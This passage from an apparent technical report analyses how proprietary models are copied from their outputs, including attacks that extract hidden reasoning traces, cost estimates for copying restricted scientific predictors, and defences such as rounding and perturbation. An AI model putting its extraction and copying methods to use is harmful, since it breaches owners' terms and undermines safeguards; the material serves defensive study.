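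The researchers collected 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model that returned only text, and used them to train five smaller models. They compared the discriminator method with ordinary training on the same answers, with three passes through the data for each. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rated the results on 500 held-out prompts. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Ordinary training on text | Text with a discriminator |
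|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The discriminator added between 0.5 and 1.6 points without any more answers from the target. It helped more on unfamiliar prompts. On a separate set called Dolly, ordinary training lowered the scores of all three Qwen students, while the discriminator method raised the scores of all five students. It probably required more computing, since the student had to write new answers throughout and the discriminator also needed training.

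The largest student scored higher than its teacher, but this reflects the rating method more than the student's ability. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer it had written, so the test measured the general quality of chat replies. A student could do well on it and still lack GPT-5-Chat's knowledge. For each experiment, Chi and colleagues reported the saved version of the model with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable answer lengths, which may have inflated the scores somewhat.

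When the researchers stopped updating the discriminator, the copy learned within about 300 steps to exploit it by writing very long answers. A target's token probabilities are less vulnerable to this because they come from the model the copier wants to imitate.

These experiments show that a copier can do on-policy training without token probabilities. They don't show how much worse the result is, because Chi and colleagues did not test a teacher that returned probabilities, and Thinking Machines Lab did not test a discriminator in their place. A fair comparison would start from the same student, use the same prompts, let it write its own answers in both cases, and change only the source of the score. An owner with full access to a target model could run this comparison.

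Methods that copy a model using only its generated text are improving. *SODA* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, assumes that anyone copying a proprietary model can expect to get only this text. An owner who withholds token probabilities should expect research on copying to concentrate on the text that the model still returns.

### Written reasoning as training data

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace, or chain of thought, can serve as an explanation, and unlike a feature attribution, it is text, which language models train on. If an answer takes 50 tokens and its trace takes 5,000, a copier who gets both has about 100 times as many tokens to learn from per query as one who gets only the answer, and the extra tokens show how to reach the answer.

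In the text-only stage of the mathematics experiment, the 400,000 answers that brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% included the reasoning of the model that wrote them. Thinking Machines Lab also cites a case in which 800,000 such examples from DeepSeek-R1 brought an older 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to 69.7% on the same problems. These results give some idea of what reasoning traces can do, but they don't show what the same number of answers without reasoning would have achieved.

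The *Issue Brief Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls reasoning traces a prime target for people who copy models without permission. OpenAI shows users a summary of the trace and keeps the exact text private. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026), it calls this private text "protected reasoning" and defines it as the model's internal record for working through a task.

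OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes an internal study of how much the exact traces add. The teacher, a model of the same class as OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model. One learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use that a user would normally see. The other had access to the exact traces.

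OpenAI first trained both students to imitate the teacher's material, then briefly trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. It tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known software weaknesses, and on a second security test, SEC-bench Pro. The percentage scores below come from OpenAI's charts, as reported by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The token budget limits how much a student can write during the test.

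| Stage | Token budget | Test | Visible outputs | Exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | about 520,000 | ExploitBench | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| After imitation | about 520,000 | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | ExploitBench | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | about 16,000 | ExploitBench | 18.0 | 13.6 |

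After imitation alone, the student with the exact traces usually did better. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report on the study, that student kept its lead after reinforcement learning only at the largest budget tested, and the other student did better at smaller ones. At that largest budget, the lead fell from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro but grew from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench.

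The reversal may have occurred because the student trained on the exact traces had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens under a small budget. If so, a copier with enough computing power would still prefer the traces, and an owner could take little reassurance from the results at small budgets.

Reinforcement learning made a larger difference than the traces did. At the largest budget, it added 12.3 points on ExploitBench and 29.1 on SEC-bench Pro to the student that had seen only visible outputs, raising its scores well above the other student's scores after imitation. Hiding the traces therefore gives less protection against a copier who has many problems with answers that a computer can check. Programming and security provide many such problems, but experimental science often doesn't, because checking an answer may take months in a laboratory. Traces could therefore matter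 more there.

The design comes close to measuring marginal leakage, because the students shared a starting point and were compared against the outputs that users normally get. But OpenAI ran the study on its own models and has a commercial interest in keeping traces private. It used only one starting model and plans to test other students and training procedures. Its conclusion that protecting the traces can limit capability transfer fits the scores at the largest budget better than those at the smaller ones. The tests measured skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, so they provide no evidence on whether traces help a student reproduce calibrated probabilities.

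### Keeping the traces private

Hiding a reasoning trace protects it only if users can't get the model to reveal it. In 2026, the Indian Express article *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reported that researchers had recovered hidden traces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and that the companies had since patched the flaw. OpenAI has also disrupted an organised campaign to collect such traces.

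OpenAI then compared how well GPT-6 Astra, as first released, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, protected their reasoning traces. Six attacking models tried to obtain the traces, adapting to the responses they got and seeing only what an outside user would see. Their average success rate at obtaining the reasoning behind an earlier prompt was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the reasoning behind the current prompt, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

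If the rates for earlier prompts held in real use, collecting 10,000 traces would have taken about 18,500 attempts before the change and five million after it. They may not hold, because human attackers could find methods that the six models missed. The company also made these measurements itself. Because both the model and its safeguards changed, the measurements don't show how much of the improvement came from the safeguards.

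The protection has drawbacks for honest users. 日本時事新聞 reports that the newer models discard some of their saved reasoning if a developer's software edits earlier parts of a conversation, which can increase costs and delays and make answers worse. OpenAI did not publish how often its safeguards block legitimate requests. Anthropic, which announced similar measures in October 2026, said that its own rate of wrongly blocking legitimate requests was below 0.1% and that the amount of reasoning extracted through its systems had fallen at least tenfold.

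Hiding the reasoning would do more harm to a scientific predictor than to a general assistant. An inspector needs the numbers in Scientist AI's explanation trace, as well as the words, to audit it. A chemist could still learn from a summary that the prediction depends on a stable film. But if the summary left out the 0.8 probability for the film and the two conditional probabilities, the inspector could not confirm that they produce 0.73.

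## What a copy of a restricted scientific predictor would cost

If an output field saves a copier queries, the value of that saving depends on what queries cost. The copier's bill has three parts:

cost = (queries × price per query) + inputs + training

Inputs are whatever the copier spends on finding or preparing the questions. Training covers computing and staff, including the runs that fail. If the owner caps the number of queries, the copier also has to wait:

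collection time = queries ÷ daily cap

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone wants to copy the battery predictor from its text answers. A million queries at $0.05 each cost $50,000 and training costs $200,000, for a total of $250,000. The questions cost nothing because the recipes are public. If the interface also returned probabilities and explanations, and the copier needed only a tenth as many queries, the queries would cost $5,000 and the total would fall to $205,000, a saving of 18%. Even if queries were free, the copier would save only 20%, because they would still have to pay for training.

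The effect on time is much larger. Under a cap of 1,000 queries a day, the same tenfold cut in queries shortens collection from 1,000 days to 100. The owner may well replace the model within 1,000 days, but 100 days is a practical length for a project. Richer outputs therefore matter most where access is capped, and an owner who chose a cap for a text-only interface should recalculate it before adding output fields.

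The copier could instead train a predictor from scratch. Suppose that would take 20,000 cell tests at $200 each, in a laboratory that can run 4,000 tests at a time for 250 days.

| Route | Answers needed | Cost of answers | Training | Total | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 20,000 tests | $4,000,000 | $200,000 | $4,200,000 | 1,250 days |
| Copy from text answers | 1,000,000 queries | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1,000 days |
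| Copy from richer answers | 100,000 queries | $5,000 | $200,000 | $205,000 | 100 days |

The two copies cost 6% and 5% as much as the predictor trained from scratch. Nearly all of the savings come from having the target's answers in any form, so making the outputs less informative would hardly change the copier's budget. The table assumes that all three models end up equally good, which favors the copies.

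At $5 a query, the text route would cost $5.2 million and the route using richer answers $700,000, a saving of 87%. An owner could charge ten times as much for the richer answers, and the copier would then save time but no money.

The tenfold cut is an assumption. In the experiments on explanations, the measured savings ranged from none, for some feature rankings, to a hundredfold, for gradients compared with labels on a small digit classifier. An owner would have to measure the savings on their own system.

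### Public inputs and expensive answers

In many sciences the inputs are public and the answers are scarce, whereas someone copying an image classifier may struggle to find suitable images to submit. Proteins are an extreme case. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) reports that researchers know billions of protein sequences but had determined the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins, each of which took months to years of work. One public database that the AlphaFold team built covers 2.2 billion sequences, so a copier would not run out of inputs. The released AlphaFold code predicts the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids in about a minute on one graphics processor, not counting the search for related sequences.

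A model's predictions can also be good enough to train other models. *Predicting Structural Susceptibility of Proteins to Proteolytic Processing* describes a model that predicts where enzymes can cut a protein. The model performed better when AlphaFold's predicted structures were added to its training set than when it was trained on experimental structures alone. The researchers had to leave some features, such as the temperature factor, out of both versions because only experiments provide them.

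A copier doesn't need the target to get those 100,000 structures, though, because they are already public. The interface is more useful to a copier when the target learned from private measurements. In Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, Robin Röhm of Apheris, a Berlin company, estimates that only about 2% of the structures in public databases include a druglike molecule. Drug companies hold thousands more. In a project run by Apheris, several of them train a shared model on about 20,000 protein–drug pairs without showing one another the data. If such a model were available through an API, its answers might be the only way for outsiders to benefit from those measurements.

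### Protein structure prediction

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, was trained partly on predicted structures. Jumper and colleagues first trained a model on experimental structures and used it to predict structures for 355,993 other sequences. They kept the highest-confidence predictions and trained the same architecture again from scratch, drawing 75% of the training examples from the predictions and 25% from experiments. They also cropped the proteins and removed some of the related sequences supplied with each one, to make the old predictions harder for the new model to reproduce. The new model was considerably more accurate than one trained on experimental structures alone.

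In that case, the model producing the answers was no larger than the one learning from them. A copier who starts with a weaker model than the target would presumably gain at least as much. However, the AlphaFold team had the original training data and the full model design, which a copier might not have.

Anyone who had the weights could generate predictions with fairly little computing time. At 1.1 minutes each, 355,993 predictions would take about 6,500 hours on one graphics processor, plus the time to search the sequence databases. Training the final model took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips.

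An outsider using a capped service would face a very different timetable. AlphaFold Server is a free website that runs AlphaFold 3, a later model that also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. The European Bioinformatics Institute's training page *AlphaFold Server* gives the limit as 30 jobs per user per day, with up to 5,000 tokens in each job. A token here is an amino acid, a nucleotide or one atom of a small molecule. The daily limit was once 20 jobs, according to Texas A&M HPRC's *ACES AlphaFold3 Protein Structure Prediction RCS2025* (2025).

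Nobody has published an estimate of how many predictions it would take to copy AlphaFold 3, but Google DeepMind used 355,993 predictions to improve AlphaFold 2. At 30 jobs a day, one user would need about 32 years to collect that many. The jobs are free, so richer outputs would save the user only time, by reducing the number of queries needed. Even a tenfold reduction would leave more than three years of queries.

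Each job returns a great deal. EMBL-EBI's *Interpreting results from AlphaFold Server* lists five predicted structures, each with several measures of confidence:

- The pLDDT score gives the model's confidence in the position of each atom.
- The predicted aligned error (PAE) is a table of the expected error in one token's position when the structure is lined up on another token, for every pair.
- A second table gives the probability that each pair of tokens is within 8 ångströms, which counts as being in contact.
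- Two overall scores, pTM and ipTM, rate the whole structure and the interfaces between its molecules.

A protein of 400 amino acids has roughly 3,200 non-hydrogen atoms, so one structure consists of about 9,600 coordinates. The two tables add 320,000 numbers, over thirty times as many, but they don't necessarily leak thirty times as much information, because neighbouring entries tend to be similar and the coordinates already show which tokens are probably in contact.

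The most obvious use of confidence scores in training is to filter the data. *NeoaPred* describes a model of how short protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system. Its developers predicted 48,930 structures, discarded those with a confidence score (pLDDT) below 92, and trained on the remaining 7,860. The scores had a correlation of 0.72 with a standard measure of true accuracy. A copier who filtered this strictly through an API would pay for about six queries for every answer kept. Withholding the scores would be a serious loss to biologists, who use them to decide which parts of a structure to trust.

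Google DeepMind also restricts copying by contract. AlphaFold Server's terms forbid users from training similar structure predictors on its outputs, and the request form for the model's weights (Google DeepMind, *AlphaFold 3*) contains the same ban. The weights have been available for non-commercial research since November 2024 (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, 2024). Researchers who have them can avoid the server's daily cap and make as many predictions as their computers allow, so the terms are the main restriction on copying.

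The company has similar rules for AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of genetic variants. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* prohibits using outputs to train similar models. The company's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which covers the downloadable model, prohibits training any machine-learning model on outputs unless the terms expressly allow it.

Terms like these expose the copier to legal risk but don't change the number of queries needed. Some people who would be willing to comply may not know what the terms say. The American law firm Foley Hoag warns in *The AI Tools Speeding Up Drug Discovery Come With Risky Fine Print* (2026) that researchers routinely accept such agreements without reading them.

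Training OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, didn't require AlphaFold 3's outputs. NVIDIA's description of the model lists about 400,000 experimental structures and several sets of predicted ones, about 13 million complexes in total. OpenFold3's developers made the predictions with AlphaFold 2, whose weights Google DeepMind had released openly. Collecting 13 million predictions from AlphaFold 3 at 30 jobs a day would have taken one user almost 1,200 years.

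In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium reported that its model was competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most of the kinds of molecules in the consortium's own evaluation. The consortium has also published the training data, including the predicted structures. *OpenFold3 Training Data* gives the licence as CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse the data with attribution, so the next developer can skip generating those predictions.

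That step seems to have been expensive. SandboxAQ, a company that contributed to OpenFold3, says data generation took 40 million CPU hours and the project used another 5 million GPU hours beyond model training. At an assumed $0.02 per CPU hour and $2 per GPU hour, these would cost $800,000 and $10 million. The hour counts are only a rough guide because they come from a marketing page, which also lists 40 million synthetic structures where NVIDIA's description gives 13 million.

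For the owner of a restricted model, OpenFold3 mainly shows how much the baseline matters. An older open model can supply many of the answers that would otherwise have to come from the restricted one, and capping use of the restricted model doesn't prevent this. The restricted interface reveals the most on questions the older model gets wrong.

### Interatomic potentials

An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. Chemists use these models in place of density functional theory (DFT), a much slower quantum-mechanical calculation. The field treats DFT results as the correct answers, so someone copying a model can compute them and doesn't need a laboratory.

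Most users want forces as well as energies. The forces are the negative of the energy's input gradient, but here they are predictions rather than an explanation. A structure of 50 atoms has 150 coordinates, so it has one energy and 150 force components.

The Hessian gives the rate at which each force component changes as each coordinate changes. For 50 atoms, it is a table of 150 × 150 = 22,500 numbers, of which 11,325 are different because the table is symmetric. Chemists use the Hessian to calculate how molecules vibrate.

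In *Towards Fast, Specialized Machine Learning Force Fields* (2025), Amin, Raja and Krishnapriyan used Hessians to distil large general potentials into small specialised ones. They trained each student on DFT energies and forces for a narrow class of structures, and penalised differences between its Hessian and the teacher's. In the table below, the teacher is MACE-OFF, a public model for organic molecules, and the student has about a seventh as many parameters. The errors are average differences from DFT forces on new structures, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström.

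| Structures | Number in training | Teacher's error | Student without teacher | Student with teacher's forces | Student with teacher's Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules (monomers) | 14,331 | 6.6 | 11.3 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| Amino acids in water | 805 | 19.4 | 22.4 | not reported | 11.6 |
| Molecules with iodine | 11,171 | 15.3 | 23.4 | 26.1 | 14.7 |

With only 805 structures, the Hessians roughly halved the student's error and made it more accurate than its teacher. Even an inaccurate teacher can help. On materials containing yttrium, a different teacher had an error of 45.2, although its training data included the test structures. A student trained without a teacher had an error of 32.5, and adding that teacher's Hessians reduced the error to 21.3. With one type of student, though, the Hessians raised the error for the buckyball catcher, a large molecule, from 8.4 to 9.9.

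The column for the teacher's forces needs to be read differently, because in that test Amin and colleagues replaced the DFT forces with the teacher's less accurate ones. They conclude that forces are much worse to distil than Hessians. But a copier may have no DFT forces to replace, which makes the result less reassuring for the model's owner. The student trained on the teacher's forces came within three points of the one trained on DFT forces, and with another type of student the two did almost equally well (25.0 for both on small molecules, and 51.7 against 51.2 on molecules with iodine). These students still had DFT energies, so the test doesn't show what a copier could do with the teacher's outputs alone.

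These experiments also don't show how many fewer structures a copier would need with Hessians, because Amin and colleagues kept the number of structures fixed and compared the errors. A copier's budget depends on how many structures it takes to reach a given error. They did find that using one randomly chosen row of the Hessian at each training step worked as well as using several. But the student got a new random row each time it returned to a structure, so this doesn't show that a copier needs only one row per structure.

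The number of queries needed to replace a field gives a rough idea of how useful that field is to a copier. A copier who receives only forces can estimate the Hessian by moving each coordinate slightly and measuring how the forces change. For 50 atoms, that takes 151 queries, one for the original structure and one for each coordinate. A copier who receives only energies needs 11,476. The table applies these counts to 805 structures of 50 atoms each, using the invented price and cap from the battery example.

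| What each answer contains | Queries per structure | Queries for 805 structures | Cost at $0.05 | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 11,476 | 9,238,180 | $462,000 | 25 years |
| Energy and forces | 151 | 121,555 | $6,100 | 122 days |
| Energy, forces and Hessian | 1 | 805 | $40 | 1 day |

Training is so cheap here that richer outputs save a lot of money as well as time. Amin and colleagues' student for the 805 amino-acid structures took 15.2 hours to train on one graphics processor, which would cost about $30 at $2 an hour. Its teacher took 336 hours on faster hardware. The largest teacher took 34,400 hours, while one of its specialised students took 87.

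The table exaggerates the advantage in one respect, because a copier who saw only energies would probably learn more by asking about new structures than by using 11,476 queries to estimate one Hessian. Estimating a Hessian from energies also requires very precise outputs, since it depends on small differences between nearly equal numbers.

A cap of 1,000 queries a day isn't realistic for this kind of predictor. Its main use is molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms by recalculating the forces on them at every step. Amin and colleagues note that a realistic simulation can have over a million steps, and a million steps would take 1,000 days under that cap. The owner of a potential would therefore have to allow ordinary users more queries than someone might need to copy it.

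### Evidence of unauthorised copying

All of this work on proteins and potentials was legitimate. Google DeepMind and the developers of *NeoaPred* trained on predictions from their own models. The OpenFold3 developers and Amin and colleagues used weights that anyone could download, and the researchers who modelled enzyme cuts used AlphaFold predictions that were already public. None of them had to pay for queries or wait for a daily quota to renew. Their spending is a fair guide to what an outsider would pay for the same training, but not to what an outsider would pay to obtain the answers.

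A news search found no documented case of anyone copying a scientific predictor without permission. This is weak evidence that such copying is rare, because one search could easily miss a case, and an owner might not notice a copy or might prefer not to announce it.

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said that copying lets competitors acquire capabilities at "a fraction of the cost" of developing them, but that phrase is too vague to give a cost estimate, and the company has a commercial interest in the claim.

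At the illustrative price of $0.05 per exchange, the alleged 16 million exchanges would cost $800,000, which a large company could easily afford. They average fewer than 700 per account, less than the battery example's cap would allow in a single day. The 1,000-day estimate for copying from text holds only if the owner can stop one copier from using many accounts.

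## Returning coarser outputs

In the battery example, richer outputs cut the time needed to copy the predictor from 1,000 days to 100. An owner can restore some of that time by coarsening the outputs, which means making them less exact. The mildest option is to round the probability. Harsher options include sorting it into wide bins, listing only the top answers, or dropping the probability altogether. An owner can also add noise or deliberately alter the numbers, but then users see probabilities that the model never produced.

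### Fewer decimals

Rounding to two decimals moves a probability by at most 0.005. This hides more when the probability is near 0 or 1, because someone solving for a logistic model works with the logit, which changes 1/(p(1 − p)) times as fast as the probability. Near 0.5 that factor is 4, so rounding changes the logit by at most 0.02. A displayed 0.99 covers probabilities from 0.985 to 0.995, whose logits run from 4.18 to 5.29. The logit of 0.99 is 4.60, so the true logit can be 0.4 lower or 0.7 higher. Above 0.995 the display reads 1.00, and the logit could be anything over 5.29.

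Rounding to two decimals therefore hides little in the middle of the range but a lot near 0 and 1. It hardly protects a simple model, because mid-range answers are enough to solve for it. The three probabilities used earlier to recover the two-feature battery model had only two decimals. If the interface had rounded them to tenths (0.7, 0.5 and 0.9), the copier would have predicted 0.79 instead of 0.73 for a cell with both settings high. More queries would shrink that error, since rounding errors on different inputs partly cancel.

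Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding the returned probabilities on multiclass logistic regressions, with budgets of up to 100 queries per parameter. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference to the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack using labels alone. At the time, BigML already rounded to five decimals, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits.

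Rounding protected most of the tested decision trees better, because the attack on trees uses the confidence value to tell groups of inputs apart, and rounding makes more groups share a value. For most of the trees that sort inputs into classes, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. Two trees leaked as much as before until the values were rounded to two decimals. Rounding the confidence had no effect on trees that predict a quantity, because the quantity itself identified the group.

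Newer work on recovering a network's parameters suggests that such tests can overstate the defence's strength if the attack stays fixed. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026), rounding to four decimals limited an attack's recovery score to 0.33, but the score rose to 0.92 once the researchers adjusted the attack to the rounding. Adding a tiny amount of random noise gave a similar pattern. The paper covers one network component and doesn't claim that rounding can never work. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes a study by Noman and colleagues in which rounding disrupted the original attack but not an adapted one. An owner should therefore test rounding against attacks adapted to it.

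### Bins and rare hazards

The Brier score is a common measure of how much accuracy honest users lose to rounding. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. For a calibrated predictor, rounding raises the score by the average squared rounding error. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and rounded in steps of size s, the increase is s²/12.

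| Step | Largest logit error near 0.5 | Largest logit error near 0.99 | Added to the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.00000008 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.000008 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | no limit | 0.0008 |
| 1 (a hard label) | no limit | no limit | 0.083 |

A calibrated predictor with evenly spread probabilities has a Brier score of 0.167. Rounding the probabilities to steps of 0.1 makes that score only half a percent worse.

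Coarser outputs can make a predictor useless for rare hazards. Suppose the chance that a cell catches fire is 0.001 with one additive and 0.04 with another. Out of 10,000 cells with each additive, about 10 would catch fire with the first and 400 with the second, yet the interface shows 0 for both. The Brier score barely changes, because even the larger error adds only 0.04² = 0.0016. A manufacturer who will accept a fire risk of up to 1% can't tell which additive passes, and might take the 0 to mean that cells with either additive can't catch fire.

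Unequal bins avoid this. An interface could use steps of 0.1 in the middle and finer bins near the ends, such as 0.001 to 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.05. It could also place bin edges at the thresholds its users apply. Very wide bins also distort high probabilities. With steps of 0.25, a posterior of 0.88 rounds to 1, which counts as a failure under the Scientist AI safety case at a tolerance of 0.1.

Binning probabilities protects a model less than the small number of possible outputs suggests. Hard labels hide the scale of a logistic regression, but bins with edges at 0.5 and 0.9 reveal it. The logit is 0 at the first edge and 2.2 at the second, so a copier can work out the scale from the distance between the two boundaries. Copying the whole model this way takes about as many queries as copying it without the scale from hard labels, roughly 2,000 for 100 features.

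Probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth are still informative to someone training a copy. When the true probability is 0.73, a copier would have to average about 240 sampled answers to match the typical accuracy of one rounded probability. This comparison slightly overstates the value of rounded probabilities, because rounding errors, unlike sampling errors, don't cancel across similar questions that all return 0.7. But rounding to tenths probably leaves most of the advantage that probabilities have over sampled text.

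### Top answers only, and hard labels

When a question has many possible answers, an interface can return probabilities for only the few most likely ones. This hides no information for a yes/no statement, because either probability determines the other.

Suppose the predictor gives these probabilities for which part of a battery cell will fail first: anode 0.46, cathode 0.31, electrolyte 0.15, separator 0.05 and casing 0.03. If the interface shows only the top two, the user knows that the other three add up to 0.23. An engineer may care more about the separator than the anode, because a failed separator can short-circuit the cell, but would know only that the separator's probability is between 0 and 0.23.

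Coarser outputs seem to hinder someone copying the model less than an engineer using it. When Jagielski and colleagues returned only five of 1,000 probabilities, the copy's fidelity barely changed. *DivQAT* (2025), a paper on a different defence, calls such truncation too simple to stop current attackers. Commercial language-model providers have used it anyway. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) reports that OpenAI's interface at the time returned 2% of the available probabilities and AI21 Studio's returned 0.03%. The paper argues that this harms ordinary users and makes the models harder for outsiders to examine.

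Returning only hard labels, with no probabilities, is the most extreme form of truncation. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) tested this against a copier with 50,000 queries. The copy's accuracy fell by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 23.4 points on CUB200, a set of pictures of 200 bird species. A label omits more information when there are more possible classes, and CUB200 also has fewer pictures of each class.

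The size of the query budget matters too. Shi and colleagues found a gap of about seven points on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries, a tenth as many. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) found that a copier who had to discard the probabilities needed about four times as many queries on CIFAR-10.

Honest users lose nearly all the benefit of a calibrated predictor. The Brier score rises by 0.083, which is 100 times the increase from rounding to tenths, and users can no longer apply their own thresholds.

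### Random noise

Rounding and truncation remove information, but the only error they introduce is rounding error. Adding random noise introduces other errors, which affect honest users more than copiers.

Suppose the interface adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every probability. A chemist who asks once gets the full error, which adds 0.0025 to the Brier score, three times as much as rounding to tenths. Someone who asked the same question 100 times and averaged the answers would cut the standard deviation to 0.005. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) leaves random noise out of its analysis for this reason. An owner can prevent this averaging by adding the same noise each time a question is repeated, but training a copy still averages out the noise across similar questions.

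The measured protection is small. Mazeika and colleagues tried a defence that shifted probability towards a randomly chosen wrong answer. When it lowered the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by one percentage point, it raised the copy's error only from 9.0% to 9.8%.

Differential privacy is a more principled use of noise. It limits how much any single training record can change the result, usually by adding noise during training, but it doesn't protect the model itself. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The method is perfectly private, yet anyone could copy the resulting model. They suggest applying the guarantee to the model's parameters instead, but leave open how that would work. In one comparison by Orekondy and colleagues, keeping the copy's accuracy below 70% with either private training or random noise lowered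 the target's own accuracy by tens of points.

### Alterations designed to spoil training

An owner who carefully chooses how to alter the returned probabilities can damage a copy's training more with the same amount of change. When a copy trains on the target's answer to a question, each possible answer corresponds to a direction in which the copy's parameters could move. The training step is the sum of these directions, weighted by the returned probabilities, so shifting probability from one answer to another changes the step's direction.

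Orekondy and colleagues choose the shift that turns the copy's training step as far as possible from its proper direction. Mazeika and colleagues push every step in the same unhelpful direction, so that the effects of different answers add up instead of cancelling. Neither method has access to the copy's parameters, so both calculate the shift on a stand-in network and rely on the effect carrying over to the copy. Mazeika and colleagues' method also needs less computing. It adds roughly the equivalent of three more predictions by the stand-in, while Orekondy and colleagues' method needs a separate calculation for every possible answer.

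The table shows the results against copiers who chose their pictures in advance. All accuracies are percentages.

| Defence | Data set | Queries | Copy's accuracy without defence | Copy's accuracy with defence | Accuracy the target loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 78.7 | 78.5 | none |
| Hard labels | CUB200 | 50,000 | 65.1 | 41.7 | none |
| Orekondy and colleagues | MNIST digits | 50,000 | 99.1 | 69.8 | under 1 point |
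| Orekondy and colleagues | CUB200 | 50,000 | 65.1 | 41.9 | 2 points |
| Mazeika and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 183,763 | 91.0 | 83.6 | 1 point |
| Mazeika and colleagues | CUB200 | 30,000 | 59.7 | 45.9 | 1 point |

On CUB200, the earlier method harmed the copy no more than hard labels did, and hard labels did not reduce the target's accuracy. The earlier method's advantage is that users still receive probabilities, though inaccurate ones.

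The last column counts only changes in the top answer, so it badly understates the cost for a calibrated predictor. To bring the MNIST copy below 80%, Orekondy and colleagues had to move nearly half of the probability from some answers to others. On a yes/no statement, a shift that large would turn 0.73 into about 0.26. Mazeika and colleagues also report the copy's error for a fixed average amount of probability moved:

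| Data set | No defence | 0.05 moved | 0.10 moved | 0.25 moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.0% | 9.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.5% | 36.5% | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| CUB200 | 40.3% | 41.8% | 44.6% | 55.6% |

Moving the returned probabilities by 0.05 on average hardly affects the copy, but on yes/no statements it would add at least 0.0025 to the Brier score, as much as the random noise above. Moving them by 0.25 does make the copy worse, but it would add at least 0.0625 to the score, three quarters of the increase from returning no probability at all.

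These experiments used classifiers with at least ten possible answers, and the method can do much less with a yes/no predictor. With only two answers, the training step is (p − q) times a single direction, where p is the returned probability and q is the copy's. Changing p can lengthen, shorten or reverse the step but can't otherwise change its direction. A copy trained for long enough will then settle near the returned probabilities, so it ends up about as wrong as the numbers that honest users see.

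A copier can also ignore the probabilities and train only on the top answer. If a defence never changes the top answer, the copy still reaches whatever accuracy hard labels allow. Lee and colleagues concede that this attack works against every such defence, including their own. In the CIFAR-10 test by Orekondy and colleagues, the copier regained all of the lost accuracy this way in the best case. Their main defence still held the copy nine points below its undefended accuracy, but only because the defence sometimes returns a wrong top answer.

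Tang and colleagues designed ModelGuard to defend against a copier who knows the owner's rule for altering probabilities and tries to recover the original ones before training. Such a copier could reverse a rule that lowered every probability by a tenth of its value. The stronger version of ModelGuard therefore aims to leave as much uncertainty as possible about the original probabilities, even if the copier makes the best possible estimate. It limits the total change to the probabilities and keeps the top answer the same.

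Rounding has the same property on a small scale. Someone who sees 0.7 and knows the rule still can't tell whether the original was 0.66 or 0.74. Tang and colleagues report that ModelGuard balances protection and usefulness better than earlier defences against copiers of this kind. But because ModelGuard never changes the top answer, it can at most remove the advantage of probabilities over hard labels.

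### Less detailed explanations

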